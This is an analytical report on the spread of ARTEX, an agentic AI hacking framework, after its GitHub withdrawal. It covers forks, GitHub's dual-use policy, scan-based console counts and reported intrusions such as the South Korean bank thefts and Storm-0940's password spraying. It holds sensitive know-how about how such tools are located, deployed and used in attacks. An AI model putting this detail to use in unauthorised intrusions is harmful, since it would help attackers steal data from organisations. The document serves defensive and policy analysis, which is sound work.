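No fork is publicly known to have fixed the flaws, though the findings were only about a week old in early December, which is little time for a redesign. Getting a fix to users would be harder than writing it. When an open-source project is actively maintained, the main developer publishes a fix and the owners of forks can copy it. With the original repository gone, each owner has to hear about the flaws and decide whose fix to trust. A fix in ScopeWeaver would not reach users of the English translation unless someone copied it over. Autumn-27 may be fixing the same flaws in the closed-source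 version, but that would not help the open copies.

NebuSec found these flaws in unmodified copies, so the withdrawal didn't create them. Autumn-27 might never have dealt with them, but the withdrawal left the open copies without the person best placed to do so. There is therefore a stronger case that it hurt the copies' safety than their performance, since the fork Tracebit tested attacked its targets very effectively.

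Authorised testers probably lose most from the neglect of ARTEX, because they have clients to protect and legal limits to observe, but they can switch to a safer tool. The neglect may even help organisations under attack. If Autumn-27 had stayed and repaired ARTEX in public, criminals could have downloaded the safer version too. Many of them are probably still running copies that expose their own passwords and keys to the systems they attack.

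## What redistributors say and what GitHub's rules allow

ARTEX stayed on GitHub after 8 October because other people kept publishing it and GitHub apparently let them. Two of these people told a reporter why they did it. GitHub is not known to have commented publicly on the forks, but it has a detailed rule on hacking tools. The rule resulted from a 2021 dispute over code that attacked a Microsoft product.

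### Two people who host copies

Cox quotes two people who were hosting versions of ARTEX on GitHub in late November. One, who uses a pseudonym, said, "I'm not going to remove the repository." This person argued that the code was already everywhere, as the FBI's alert acknowledges, and that deleting one repository would remove "the maintained version and its fixes, not the capability".

The other is the chief technology officer of an AI marketing company. On 3 November a GitHub user complained on the project's public page that someone had attacked their service with ARTEX. The user asked the executive to take the project down, or at least restrict it until it had safeguards. The executive replied that it would stay up, pointed out that its terms allow only authorised use, and suggested that the user work with law enforcement. The user said they had already contacted law enforcement.

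Those terms have little legal force if the fork carries the original licence, which doesn't allow added restrictions of this kind. They serve as a notice to honest users, but whoever attacked the complainant's service presumably ignored them.

Neither host claimed that ARTEX is harmless. The pseudonymous host called the damage real and said that breaking into systems and taking data is a crime, whoever does it. This host thinks ARTEX is useful because it automates much of a penetration tester's manual work, and that some people will misuse it for the same reason. The executive said that agentic tools could do in hours what had taken a skilled operator days. Defenders therefore need to understand the tools and have detection signatures, the patterns that security software uses to recognise an attack.

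Two hosts who agreed to talk to a journalist can't represent the owners of thousands of forks. Someone who republished ARTEX to help criminals would have had little reason to reply.

The pseudonymous host's claim about fixes suggests that somebody is still developing at least one fork. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that deletion would change nothing. If the maintained version is better than the other copies, attackers benefit from it too, and they would lose something if it were deleted. Both claims can be true only if the fixes matter to testers and not to criminals, for example because they keep the agents within the agreed scope. Cox doesn't quote the host on what the fixes do.

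### The case for leaving the code public

Part of the case for publication is that, as Cox points out, defenders have used open-source attack tools for decades to test their own or their clients' systems. Attackers have used the same tools. Cox gives the example of Metasploit, a long-established collection of exploits that Russian state hackers have used. Security professionals mostly accept this risk, and they would lose many useful tools if every tool that criminals used had to be removed.

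Defenders have already benefited from ARTEX. Tracebit used a fork to test whether decoys stop the agents, and NebuSec and Baldur Security found flaws in ARTEX by running it. In *Solo Pod*, a podcast episode for security professionals, Wilson (2026) described running ARTEX and discussed how defenders can spot and interrupt its attacks and use it to test their own systems. Small companies and independent researchers can do such work only if the code is easy to get.

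Defenders may not need the code to stay public indefinitely. Security companies could share copies among themselves, as they do with malware, although outsiders would then depend on those companies. Much of the defensive work doesn't require ARTEX. It exploits familiar weaknesses, according to ABC News, so organisations can fix them without seeing the program. The code helps most with recognising how the agents behave, and a few teams with copies can work that out and publish their findings.

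Authorised testers are in a different position, because each needs a working copy. But both testers and attackers can turn to other frameworks, so if ARTEX disappeared, testers would lose less and the public would gain less than if it had no substitutes.

### Whether attackers already have it

The case against publication is that it increases the number of people who can attack. An ordinary exploit saves time for someone who already knows how to use it. ARTEX also supplies skill, and the executive who hosts a copy told Cox that both speed and "the skill level required" had changed. Each public copy therefore gives people who could not previously carry out an intrusion the means to try one.

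Redistributors answer that attackers already have the code. Anyone who cloned ARTEX before 8 October does, but someone who first heard of it from the FBI's warning in November still had to get a copy, and a public fork was the easiest place to find one.

The console counts suggest there were many such people. If the operators of the consoles seen before the withdrawal had also set up all the later ones, each would have had to add about nine more. Some operators may have moved to new servers or kept their first consoles hidden, but existing users are unlikely to account for the whole increase. Not all the new users are criminals.

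TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*, published on 9 November, gives a little evidence about who the operators were. Researchers had found more than 1,400 exposed installations, at least a tenth of them alongside other malicious tools. Those 140 or so probably belonged to people who already had a hacking toolkit, whether criminals or red teams. Some of the remaining operators may also have been experienced, because an experienced operator may well give ARTEX its own server.

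The premise is true for existing operators but false for at least some newcomers. Even so, neither host could have stopped a newcomer by deleting a repository, because anyone who failed to find that copy would have found another within minutes. The pseudonymous host is probably right that one deletion would achieve almost nothing, but only because so many other people have kept their copies up. Each of them can make the same excuse, and it does not justify their collectively keeping ARTEX available.

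If all the prominent forks disappeared at once, a newcomer would have to search less familiar sites and risk downloading a backdoored copy. Some would give up, while others would keep looking or choose another framework, but nobody has measured the proportions. GitHub can remove the prominent forks on its own site, but no single host can remove them everywhere.

### How GitHub came to welcome hacking tools

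In March 2021 attackers were exploiting newly disclosed flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. A researcher published proof-of-concept code (code that shows a flaw can be exploited) on GitHub, and GitHub removed it. Security researchers routinely publish such code, and many objected. Microsoft owns GitHub, so the removal looked to some like an attempt to protect its own product.

At the time, GitHub banned anything that "contains or installs any active malware or exploits". Taken literally, the rule would cover much ordinary security research, including Metasploit.

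In April, GitHub's chief security officer proposed a replacement. Under the proposal in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (Hanley, 2021), GitHub would ban "actively harmful content" but welcome code merely stored in a repository to support research. GitHub asked for public comments, and some researchers thought the first draft made matters worse.

The final version was friendlier to them. In *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), published on 4 June, GitHub explicitly permitted dual-use security tools and said it would assume that people who publish them mean well. It also described when it might step in during an attack and gave users a way to appeal. During the discussion, GitHub had made clear that it did not want to judge the intentions of dual-use project owners.

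ARTEX's forks therefore fall under a rule that GitHub wrote to reassure people who publish attack tools. GitHub wrote it before agents could carry out most of an intrusion for a beginner, and was thinking mainly of exploits and of tools that need a skilled user.

### The rule applied to an ARTEX fork

GitHub forbids using its platform "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms". GitHub's examples are delivering malicious programs and running attack infrastructure, such as the servers that control hacked machines. A typical ARTEX fork does neither, because the operator attacks from their own server, which doesn't require the victim's machine to contact GitHub.

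GitHub defines technical harm as overuse of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss. It is debatable whether that covers theft. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) summarises the FBI's account of intrusions that run from reconnaissance to data exfiltration (copying data out of the victim's network). The victim usually still has the data afterwards, but security people often use "data loss" for leaks as well, so GitHub could apply the term to ARTEX attacks.

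The definition also has an exemption that probably matters more, for content that had an "implicit or explicit dual-use purpose prior to the abuse occurring". GitHub repeats it in its general acceptable use policy. Autumn-27 had presented ARTEX as a testing tool before the first known attacks, so the original repository fits the exemption well.

GitHub's rules are harder to apply to a fork published in November. By then attackers had been abusing ARTEX for three months, although nobody had yet abused that particular copy. GitHub doesn't specify whether it judges the program, which had a dual-use purpose before the abuse began, or the fork, whose owner published the code knowing about the abuse. Its promise to assume good intentions favours the owner.

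That assumption has limits, since an owner who advertised a fork as a way to rob banks would have trouble claiming a dual-use purpose. The authorised-use terms that the executive cited may therefore be more useful under GitHub's rule than as a licence, because they state a legitimate purpose. GitHub recommends that owners of potentially harmful research code describe the danger in a disclaimer and name a contact for complaints.

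GitHub recommends that people complain to a project's owner before reporting abuse. The user who complained on 3 November did so, and the owner refused. The recommendation makes sense for a misunderstanding between researchers, but it offers little to the victim of an attack when the owner accepts that people will misuse the tool and publishes it anyway.

#### When GitHub may restrict a dual-use tool

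GitHub can restrict even legitimate dual-use content in "rare cases of very widespread abuse". ARTEX seems to meet that part of the test. gHale lists ten targeted sectors from the FBI's notice, including government, energy, healthcare and defence, and the campaigns have hit organisations worldwide.

GitHub's second condition for restricting dual-use content is that the restriction must be meant to disrupt an ongoing attack or malware campaign that is using GitHub as a "CDN". A CDN, or content delivery network, is a set of servers that supplies files quickly to large numbers of machines. In a typical case, malware on a victim's computer fetches its next component from a GitHub page, and GitHub breaks the attack by removing the file. The Hacker News (2021) reported that GitHub might restrict dual-use content during active, widespread abuse, a description that makes the power look broader than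 it is.

Removing an ARTEX fork would not disrupt an attack in that way, because the operator already has the program. GitHub could read the condition more loosely, since an attacker who downloads ARTEX from the same fork onto a fresh server for each campaign is arguably using GitHub as a supplier. The company interprets its own rule, and nothing obvious would stop it from taking that view, but the wording about disrupting an ongoing attack fits the narrower reading better.

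Even then, the usual remedy would be mild. GitHub says that in most such cases it requires visitors to log in to see the content. This would block scripts that download ARTEX without an account and make downloads easier to trace, but it would hardly hinder people, since anyone can open an account for free and everyone who forked the English translation already had one. GitHub disables or removes content only as a last resort, when requiring a login isn't possible.

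The rule also applies to "that specific instance" of the content, or one copy at a time. Restrictions are temporary where feasible, and GitHub states that they are not meant to permanently purge dual-use content "or copies of that content" from the platform. GitHub could therefore remove one heavily abused fork for a while under the rule, but permanently removing every ARTEX fork would go against the rule's stated purpose.

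GitHub could change the rule. It considered special treatment for another class of AI tools in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), where it also promised to distinguish harmful misuse from legitimate dual use and to respond in proportion. A similar rule for agentic offensive frameworks would be harder to write, because GitHub can't tell from the code whether a user has the target's permission.

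GitHub can act against a large family of forks at once when it has grounds to. In November, it processed a copyright complaint against a network of 3,007 repositories, according to GeekRadar's *Why one GTA VI takedown on GitHub covered 3,007 repositories* (2026).

### What GitHub and Microsoft have done about the forks

As of early December 2026, neither GitHub nor Microsoft is known to have commented publicly on the forks, and there are no reports that GitHub has removed or restricted any of them. GitHub could have acted on a few obscure copies unnoticed, because it publishes copyright complaints but doesn't publish malware decisions in the same way. It had evidently not acted against the most prominent copies by late November. Both of Cox's interviewees were still hosting theirs on 23 November, and the English translation was still up the next day.

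Microsoft must have known about ARTEX, because its own researchers had reported the Storm-0940 attacks in October. It was therefore warning the public about ARTEX while GitHub, which it owns, hosted copies. Hosting them was consistent with the 2021 rule, which researchers had demanded partly because they did not want Microsoft to decide what stayed on GitHub based on its own interests.

GitHub may be silent because it has looked at the forks and concluded that they are allowed. It may be talking to investigators, who sometimes prefer to leave a site up and watch who uses it. Or it may not have got round to the forks yet. Its handling of two unrelated cases that autumn is relevant to this last explanation.

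### Two other cases from autumn 2026

GitHub reportedly banned vx-underground, a group that keeps a large malware archive for researchers. Working malware is closer than ARTEX to the "malicious executables" in GitHub's rule, but a research archive is the sort of dual-use project that the company promised to welcome. If GitHub applied that rule, the ban would suggest that the company can be much stricter with security projects than the rule's wording implies. But an automated filter or a mistake could equally have caused the ban. Without GitHub's reasons, it is weak evidence of how the company would treat an ARTEX fork.

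The other case raised no dual-use question. In Successful Software's *Github has not removed malicious imitation software after 3 weeks* (2026), the software developer Andy Brice describes a GitHub page that copied the name and logo of Brice's data program, Easy Data Transform. Brice reported it as an imitation on 31 August and received an automated reply. A colleague then scanned the Mac installer on the page and got several malware warnings. The installer included a background image that encouraged users to ignore such warnings.

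Brice sent GitHub this new information on 10 September and had heard nothing more by 23 September. The next day Brice wrote a blog post about it, which reached the front page of Hacker News, a popular discussion site for programmers. GitHub took the page down about ten minutes later.

GitHub took 24 days to act on the original complaint and two weeks to act on the evidence of malware, though its rule plainly covers the case. This is one developer's annoyed account, but GitHub does have many similar pages to deal with. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hundreds of GitHub repos found posing as real software to push malware*, reported in July on a campaign by Russian hackers to infect devices with programs that steal information. If GitHub can leave an obvious fake up for weeks, the survival of an obscure ARTEX fork doesn't show that anyone at the company has examined and approved it.

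GitHub probably knows about prominent forks as popular as the English translation and has so far chosen to leave them up. Brice's complaint seems to have needed publicity to get a response, which then came within minutes. ARTEX had weeks of publicity, including an FBI alert and an article in which people openly discussed hosting it on GitHub.

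## Internet scans that count ARTEX consoles

Several organisations scan the internet for exposed ARTEX consoles. Their counts are the best evidence that ARTEX kept spreading after 8 October, because nobody keeps a register of installations and fork counts are weak evidence of how many people installed it. The Hacker News writes that counting consoles over time also shows "what the takedown actually did", but the counts are much weaker evidence of the takedown's effect than of ARTEX's continued spread.

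### How a scanner recognises a console

Every machine reachable over the internet has an IP address, a number that other machines use to contact it. Scanning organisations go through these addresses, request whatever page each one offers and store the reply. To find ARTEX consoles among millions of replies, they need a feature that the consoles share and other pages lack.

The favicon, or browser-tab icon, works well for identifying software in a scan because software usually comes with its own. *Adding some Automation to the favicon.ico method of Host Recon* (VandenBrink, 2026) describes how security testers use favicons to find a client's machines. Many organisations put the same icon on all their sites, so searching for it turns up sites the tester didn't know about.

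According to the security testing company Bishop Fox, scanners run the icon through a formula called MurmurHash3, which reduces it to a 32-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, and with about 4.3 billion possible values, two different icons rarely share one by chance. A researcher who looks up ARTEX's number in a scanning company's records gets a list of every address that showed the icon. Changing one pixel almost always changes the number, so the search misses any fork with an altered icon.

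A scanner can also look for the page's title, particular files the page loads, or a name in the certificate a server uses to set up encrypted connections. The choice can greatly change the count. *Artex AI attack consoles* (Alum, 2026) reports that the security company Hunt.io found about 1,300 hosts by page title but only 19 by searching certificates for the name ARTEX.

"Exposed" means a scanner can find the console, not that anyone can log in to it. Alum corrects a TechCrunch report that more than 800 deployments were accessible without a password. Censys, apparently the source of that number, had not described any way to bypass the login or any default password.

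### Intezer's count

The largest count comes from Intezer, whose researchers used records from Validin, a company that crawls the internet and keeps a history of what it finds. According to The Hacker News, they found 8,427 addresses with an exposed ARTEX console between 1 June and 24 November, and 90% of these first appeared after the withdrawal. Fewer than 10 new consoles appeared each week in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after the withdrawal.

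About 4,200 consoles were online in the last week of the data. The median console stayed reachable for eight days, and 1,458 stayed reachable for 30 days or more.

The eight-day median probably understates how long a typical console stays online. About half of the consoles counted were still online in the final week, so their full lifetimes were still unknown. A console that first appeared in mid-November, for example, could not have reached 30 days by November 24. Unless Intezer corrected for this, the true median is longer.

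A console that disappears from scan records may still be running. Its operator may have moved it to another server or put it behind a firewall.

About three-quarters of the consoles found by scans used ARTEX's default port, the numbered channel the program listens on unless its operator picks another. Both beginners and experienced people who set up many servers from one template leave default settings unchanged.

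### Counts from other organisations

Censys looked at a much shorter period, 3 and 4 November, and found 1,465 hosts (machines with their own address) that exposed an ARTEX console. Poireault reports that about 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured servers, which left roughly 815 deployments that looked distinct.

Alum divides the 650 into 493 hosts on one provider's network and 157 on another's. The 493 all had the same arrangement of open ports, and the 157 shared a template with the same control panel and mail server. Censys took this as a sign that somebody was buying servers in bulk and installing ARTEX on them automatically. It did not accuse the hosting providers of running the consoles.

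Check Point's *Inside ARTEX*, published on 5 November 2026, identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX at some point, 1,608 of which were live and publicly reachable at the time.

Later in the month the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet, published figures for 15 agentic offensive frameworks. Its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) reports a total of about 4,200 exposed instances on 23 November, up from just under 3,700 the day before. ARTEX made up around 70% on most days, which works out at roughly 2,600 consoles on 22 November. The total of 4,200 happens to match Intezer's figure for its final week, but Intezer counted only ARTEX, over several days.

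Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, published on 24 November, that the number of AI agents accessible via the internet, "such as 'ARTEX' or 'CyberStrikeAI'", had almost doubled since October. It did not give any totals, the starting date, the method or the list of programs it counted. The Hacker News repeated the statement six days later in an article on CyberStrikeAI, but this is not a second measurement.

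### Why the figures differ

If an operator moved one ARTEX console to a new server every week from 8 October to 24 November, Intezer's running total would include seven addresses for it. A weekly count would usually include two, the old server and the new one, and a scan on a single day would include one. All three counts are correct, but only the single-day scan matches the number of consoles the operator was running.

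| Who counted | Period | What the figure covers | ARTEX consoles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intezer, via The Hacker News | 1 June to 24 November | Every address seen at any time | 8,427 |
| Intezer, via The Hacker News | Week to 24 November | Every address seen that week | About 4,200 |
| Check Point | Up to early November | Every system found to have hosted ARTEX | 2,557 |
| Check Point | Early November | Systems live at the time | 1,608 |
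| Censys, via Poireault | 3–4 November | Hosts found in one scan | 1,465 |
| Hunt.io, via Alum | November | Hosts found by page title | About 1,300 |
| Shadowserver | 22 November | Hosts found in one day (calculated from ARTEX's share) | About 2,600 |

The late November figures are roughly consistent. The number of consoles seen during a week should equal the number already online when it starts plus the number that appear during it. Adding Intezer's 900 to 1,300 new consoles to Shadowserver's 2,600 gives 3,500 to 3,900, not far below Intezer's count of 4,200. Forks could account for some of the difference, because Shadowserver lists at least two of them, AntiFox and ScopeWeaver, separately from ARTEX.

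The three counts of live consoles from early November are also close, ranging from about 1,300 to 1,608, even though the companies worked separately and didn't all use the same method. Shadowserver's count of 2,600, made less than three weeks later, is 60% to 80% higher than the two larger ones. Some of that increase may come from differences in method, but it is probably too large for them to explain all of it.

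The running totals agree less well. At Intezer's lowest weekly rate, its list would have held about 4,400 addresses when Check Point published its total of 2,557. Check Point may have started collecting later or required stronger proof that a system ran ARTEX. An exact figure such as 7,596 therefore depends heavily on one company's data and rules.

### What the counts include and miss

Consoles that moved inflate Intezer's total, as The Hacker News acknowledges, but they can't account for all the growth. A console that has moved still appears only once in a one-day scan, and Shadowserver's figure for 22 November is about three times the 831 consoles Intezer found in the whole period before the withdrawal. This means many more consoles were running at once in late November than in early October.

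It is much less clear how many more people were running the consoles. About nine consoles appeared after the withdrawal for every one before it, but that ratio is weak evidence of how many users were new, because some people buy servers in bulk. Someone who installs ARTEX on 493 servers from a template is at most one new user, and Censys found 44% of its hosts in two blocks of identical servers like this. Without those blocks, 815 deployments remain, fewer than the 831 addresses that Intezer recorded before October 8. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Intezer didn't set aside identical servers, but they are a good reason not to treat 7,596 new consoles as 7,596 new users.

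The number of consoles can't be treated as a number of attackers, because all the counts include researchers and authorised testers. Shadowserver runs a network of honeypots, which are decoy machines that record whoever attacks them. Between 9 and 23 November, it matched traffic there to just over 80 addresses running agentic frameworks, out of around 4,000 exposed on a given day. The others could still belong to attackers, since those who choose particular victims have no reason to touch a decoy, and many send their attacks through other machines.

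Scans also miss any console that its operator has hidden. According to TechRadar, Censys pointed out that the console doesn't normally need to be public and that the real number of deployments is "likely higher". Careful criminals are presumably more likely to hide theirs. Censys also found renamed consoles, such as "ARTEX MX", which a search for the exact original title might miss. Alum therefore calls every published figure a floor. That is right for installations, but the number of operators could easily be lower than the number of consoles counted.

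A before-and-after comparison can still be valid if the bias stays the same. If scanners had always missed half the consoles, the true numbers would be twice as high, but the percentage growth would be the same. Some of these biases probably changed in October, however. Researchers had little reason to install ARTEX in August but much more once it was in the news, so their share of new consoles may have grown. Operators may also have become more or less careful about hiding their consoles. If someone had released an easy installation package that left the console open, the counts would have risen even with the same number of users.

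Most of these figures come from companies with products to sell, and such companies have a motive to lead with the largest number available, which is the running total. In *ARTEX and AI Attack Tools*, published on the Censys blog a week after the company's count came out, Lake (2026) used ARTEX to argue that security teams need intelligence from first-party internet scanning, which Censys offers. The Hacker News's link to Intezer's study carries a marketing tag of the kind companies use to count the readers an article sends them. This commercial interest doesn't mean the scans are false, and Shadowserver, which has no product to promote, also found ARTEX far ahead of the other frameworks.

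### Growth before the withdrawal

By Intezer's totals, 831 consoles appeared before the withdrawal. Fewer than 10 a week appeared in August, or fewer than 50 that month. Hardly any can have appeared in June or July, because Autumn-27 published ARTEX only on 26 July. Nearly 800 must therefore have appeared between 1 September and 7 October, about 150 a week.

ARTEX was thus already spreading at least 15 times as fast as in August while its official page was still up. After the withdrawal, 7,596 consoles appeared in 47 days, or about 1,130 a week, which is seven to eight times the average for September and early October. The later increase was far larger in absolute numbers but proportionally smaller.

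The average of 150 new consoles a week is also a poor guide to the pace just before 8 October. ARTEX was adding around 10 a week at the start of September, so if that number rose fairly steadily, it must have been well above 150 by the end of the period. If it rose by the same amount each week, it would have reached nearly 300.

The weekly number could have been higher still if it had doubled throughout, from 20 in the first week of September to 40, 80, 160, 320 and then 640 in the week of the withdrawal. The consoles added before 8 October would then total roughly 800, which matches Intezer's count. Continued doubling would have brought almost 1,300 new consoles a week by the middle of October, the top of the range Intezer found, even without the withdrawal.

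There is no proof that ARTEX grew that smoothly. One customer who set up several hundred servers in September would produce the same total, and other installations might then have been rare until the news broke. In that case, something in early October did change the trend. The totals fit continued steep growth and a sudden jump equally well, and only with week-by-week numbers for September could we distinguish them.

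After the withdrawal, the weekly number stayed between 900 and 1,300 instead of continuing to double. Growth of this kind always levels off as the people most interested in a program get hold of it, so the levelling off is weak evidence that the withdrawal worked. The earlier rise is equally weak evidence that it backfired.

The number of consoles rose quickly. If no week brought more than 1,300 new consoles, at most about 6,130 of the 7,596 appeared in the last 33 days of Intezer's data. Nearly 1,500 must therefore have appeared in the first two weeks after the withdrawal, so the FBI's alert of 13 November came much too late to have started the surge.

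### Other possible causes

The most obvious rival explanation is publicity, which began before CrowdStrike's report of 7 October. *신한 공격 추정 AI 해킹도구 아르텍스, 한국서 4개 발견* (방, 2026), published by ZDNet Korea on 4 October, named ARTEX as the tool suspected in an attack on Shinhan Bank and reported that four installations had been found in South Korea. Readers who wanted to try the program had four days to get it from the official page.

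The attack reports also advertised ARTEX by showing that it worked against banks, which Autumn-27's own description could not do. The withdrawal then became news itself. Some people may have looked for ARTEX because they read that it had been withdrawn, in which case the withdrawal backfired. But the same articles usually mentioned the attacks too, so even a reader who installed ARTEX that week might not know whether the withdrawal or the attacks had prompted them.

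Later publicity seems to have affected the consoles less than the forks. A week after the FBI's alert, people were forking the English translation much faster than average, but the number of new consoles never exceeded 1,300 a week, at most 44% more than in the slowest week after the withdrawal. People who learned of ARTEX from the alert may have saved a copy out of curiosity and never run it, or the warning may have led them to hide their consoles. If the alert did bring new operators, either there were few of them or scanners missed most of them.

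The withdrawal could have led to new installations more directly through the English translation, which appeared on GitHub the same day. But only about 1,600 of the consoles, just under a fifth, are likely to be in English. Subtracting all of them from the total after the withdrawal leaves about 6,000, or almost 900 a week. Even if the withdrawal prompted the translation, and the translation led to every English console, most of the growth would need another explanation.

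The removal could still be part of that explanation. Chinese-speaking programmers may have republished the original code because Autumn-27 removed it, and some of them may have made it easier to find or install. Evidence for this would have to come from the forks.

General interest in AI was also growing. Censys (2026) reported on 14 October that exposed AI infrastructure had grown 63% in nine months, or less than 6% a month, which is far too slow to explain the rise of ARTEX. Demand for AI hacking tools in particular could have grown much faster, and the counts for ARTEX's competitors help somewhat in judging whether it did.

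### Comparison with other frameworks

The developers of three competing frameworks, PentAGI, Cairn and CyberStrikeAI, did not withdraw them in October. If rising interest in such tools drove ARTEX's growth, these three should have grown as well. If only ARTEX grew, the cause would have to be specific to ARTEX, but it could be its quality or publicity as easily as its withdrawal.

Intezer applied the favicon method to several frameworks over the same period. According to The Hacker News, ARTEX was by far the most widely deployed, even though it was the newest. The totals for PentAGI and Cairn are too low, according to the article, because both were online before the data begins on 1 June. The data covers ARTEX's whole history but misses any PentAGI and Cairn installations that went offline before that date.

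Shadowserver's one-day counts avoid that problem. In the week to 23 November, it found around 500 exposed instances of CyberStrikeAI, while PentAGI fell from over 400 on the 17th to below 200. It gave no separate figure for Cairn, but the frameworks it grouped at the bottom totalled fewer than 100. ARTEX, with roughly 2,600, was about five times as common as CyberStrikeAI.

ARTEX had this lead even though CyberStrikeAI had been the better-known project on GitHub. An archived copy of CyberStrikeAI's page from 10 October, cited by The Hacker News, showed more than 7,400 stars, while the FBI estimated that the original ARTEX had at most 2,000. CyberStrikeAI's official page stayed up until ThreatBook removed it in late November. ARTEX therefore spread more widely without an official page than a similar program did with one, which makes it hard to argue that the page was essential. Losing the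 page didn't necessarily help ARTEX, since its win in Baidu's contest in September and the international news coverage of its link to the bank attacks could also explain its lead.

Poireault reports that Censys found CyberStrikeAI on 70 of the ARTEX hosts it identified, and software for routing or reselling access to AI models on 43 of them. The same person may install several frameworks at once, so news about ARTEX could also raise the counts for competing frameworks.

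Counts for the smaller frameworks also swing sharply. PentAGI lost half its visible instances in less than a week, and PentestCode tripled to over 600 in a day, with no known removal of code to explain either change. A bulk purchase of servers or an improvement in how Shadowserver recognises PentestCode could explain its jump. An extra 400 instances in a day is large next to ARTEX's 900 to 1,300 a week. A few such jumps in October could have made ARTEX appear to grow much faster than its number of users did.

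AntiFox, a fork of ARTEX, was the fastest-growing program in Shadowserver's data that week, rising from a handful of instances to around 200. By 22 November, AntiFox and ARTEX together made up three-quarters of everything Shadowserver found. AntiFox is further evidence that people were installing renamed versions of the code as well as saving copies of it, but it is too small to have caused the growth in October.

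Growth in ARTEX alone could account for the Swiss NCSC's statement that the number of reachable agents had almost doubled. Shadowserver found roughly 900 instances of programs other than ARTEX and AntiFox on 22 November. If there had been just as many in early October, along with at most 831 ARTEX consoles, the total would have been around 1,750, about half of the 3,700 found on 22 November. Without the NCSC's own figures, the statement is also compatible with growth across all the frameworks, measured from a later date in October.

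On this evidence, the withdrawal failed to stop ARTEX from spreading, because at least 900 new consoles appeared each week while the official page was gone. The claim that the withdrawal made ARTEX spread faster is unproven. Growth was already steep, the publicity nearly coincided with the withdrawal, and the one consequence traceable to a particular copy, the English translation, accounts for at most a minority of the new consoles.

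### Data that could separate the causes

Daily counts for the first half of October would help most. If new consoles began to surge on 4 or 5 October, the Korean news coverage would be the likelier cause. If the surge began only after 8 October, the withdrawal would remain a possible cause. Daily counts would not easily separate the effect of CrowdStrike's report from that of the withdrawal a day later, because a crawler may take several days to reach a new console and records the date of its visit, not the date of installation.

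It would also help to know which code each console ran. A console running a fork that didn't exist before 8 October must have got its copy after the withdrawal. One running the last official version could have got it from a clone made in September or from an unchanged fork in November, so the version alone wouldn't show when it was copied. Splitting the weekly numbers by language would at least show whether the number of Chinese consoles rose at the same time as the number of English ones. If it did, the translation can't have been the main cause.

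Researchers could also try to count operators instead of addresses. Censys began to do this by setting aside the two blocks of identical servers. Applying the same method to the whole period Intezer covered would show whether bulk installations began before or after the withdrawal. GitHub also shows fork owners how often people have recently cloned their repositories. If cloning jumped after a particular news story and new consoles followed, there would be much stronger evidence that publicity helped ARTEX spread.

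None of this would show what would have happened if Autumn-27 had left the page up. The best available substitute is a similar program that attracted bad publicity but stayed on GitHub, as CyberStrikeAI did until late November. Weekly counts for both programs from September onwards would show whether ARTEX began to spread faster than CyberStrikeAI before ARTEX was withdrawn or only afterwards. ThreatBook's removal of CyberStrikeAI has since created a second test with better data, because Shadowserver was already scanning for that program every day before it disappeared from GitHub, which provides an independent baseline.

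## Reports of attacks before and after the withdrawal

Reports of attacks can show whether someone using ARTEX is robbing a bank or testing its security with permission, which an internet scan can't show even when it finds the person's ARTEX console. Some reports also show how early a particular attacker had the program. The date of the attack matters more here than the date of the report, because investigators often publish weeks later. An attack first reported in November may be the work of a group that had the code in August.

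### The earliest misuse

The evidence for the earliest attacks is the vaguest. The FBI attributes the misuse that began by August only to "a variety of malicious cyber actors". The two campaigns it singles out, against South Korean financial firms and ConnectWise's customers, both came later. The FBI's alert also mostly summarizes earlier findings and cites numbered references for the August date and most of its other claims, so it gives those claims official backing but little independent evidence.

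*Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) attributes to Microsoft the finding that some intrusions reached privileged access in under three hours. Microsoft had published that finding on 21 October about a single group, Storm-0940. The FBI gives the same reference for the three-hour figure as for the ConnectWise attack. The two accounts almost certainly describe the same intrusions, so they should not be treated as separate confirmations or as evidence that every ARTEX user works that fast.

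The earliest named ARTEX attacker is Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. Microsoft gives "Storm" names to groups it has not yet fully identified. The group has been active since 2021 and was using ARTEX "as early as September 2026", according to *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026). It targeted hundreds of organisations worldwide, including governments, military bodies, chip makers, law firms and think tanks.

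Most of these attempts failed. Greig quotes Microsoft as finding that the group still gained lasting, privileged access to cloud systems at "many organizations", but gives no number.

### South Korean banks, late September to early October

The Korea Times links Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana banks to the attacks that made ARTEX famous. The attacker broke into several financial institutions and took personal information on about 67,000 people, according to the FBI.

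CrowdStrike found infrastructure behind the campaign. This is probably the best kind of evidence for identifying a tool, because investigators who can examine an attacker's servers may find the program itself or its records, and don't have to guess from what it did to the victim.

AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) reports that the suspect used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as well as ARTEX. The thefts therefore can't show how much ARTEX would have achieved alone.

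CrowdStrike was much less sure about the attacker's identity than about the software. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company found details suggesting a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province but could not confirm the link. That doubt does not weaken the evidence about the software.

Whoever it was had ARTEX while its official page was still up, and had taken the data before Autumn-27 closed it.

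Greig also mentions ARTEX attacks on Japanese financial institutions, and a report in which the security company Zscaler found ARTEX-backed attacks in dozens of industries across several countries. Zscaler published the report on 21 October, less than two weeks after the withdrawal. Some of the attacks probably began before the withdrawal, though Greig gives no dates for them.

### ConnectWise customers, October

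The best-documented attack after the withdrawal came from Storm-0940, which had already been using ARTEX for weeks.

The attack began with password guessing. Kapko reports that in the four days to 14 October, the group targeted 327 Microsoft accounts at eight organisations and made more than 151,000 failed login attempts. Headlines widely repeated the peak rate of 2,900 attempts a minute. At that rate, all 151,000 would have taken about 52 minutes, so the peak must have been brief. Most of the effort was also wasted, because nearly 98% of the activity met a lockout, according to Greig, meaning the system had blocked the account after too many wrong passwords.

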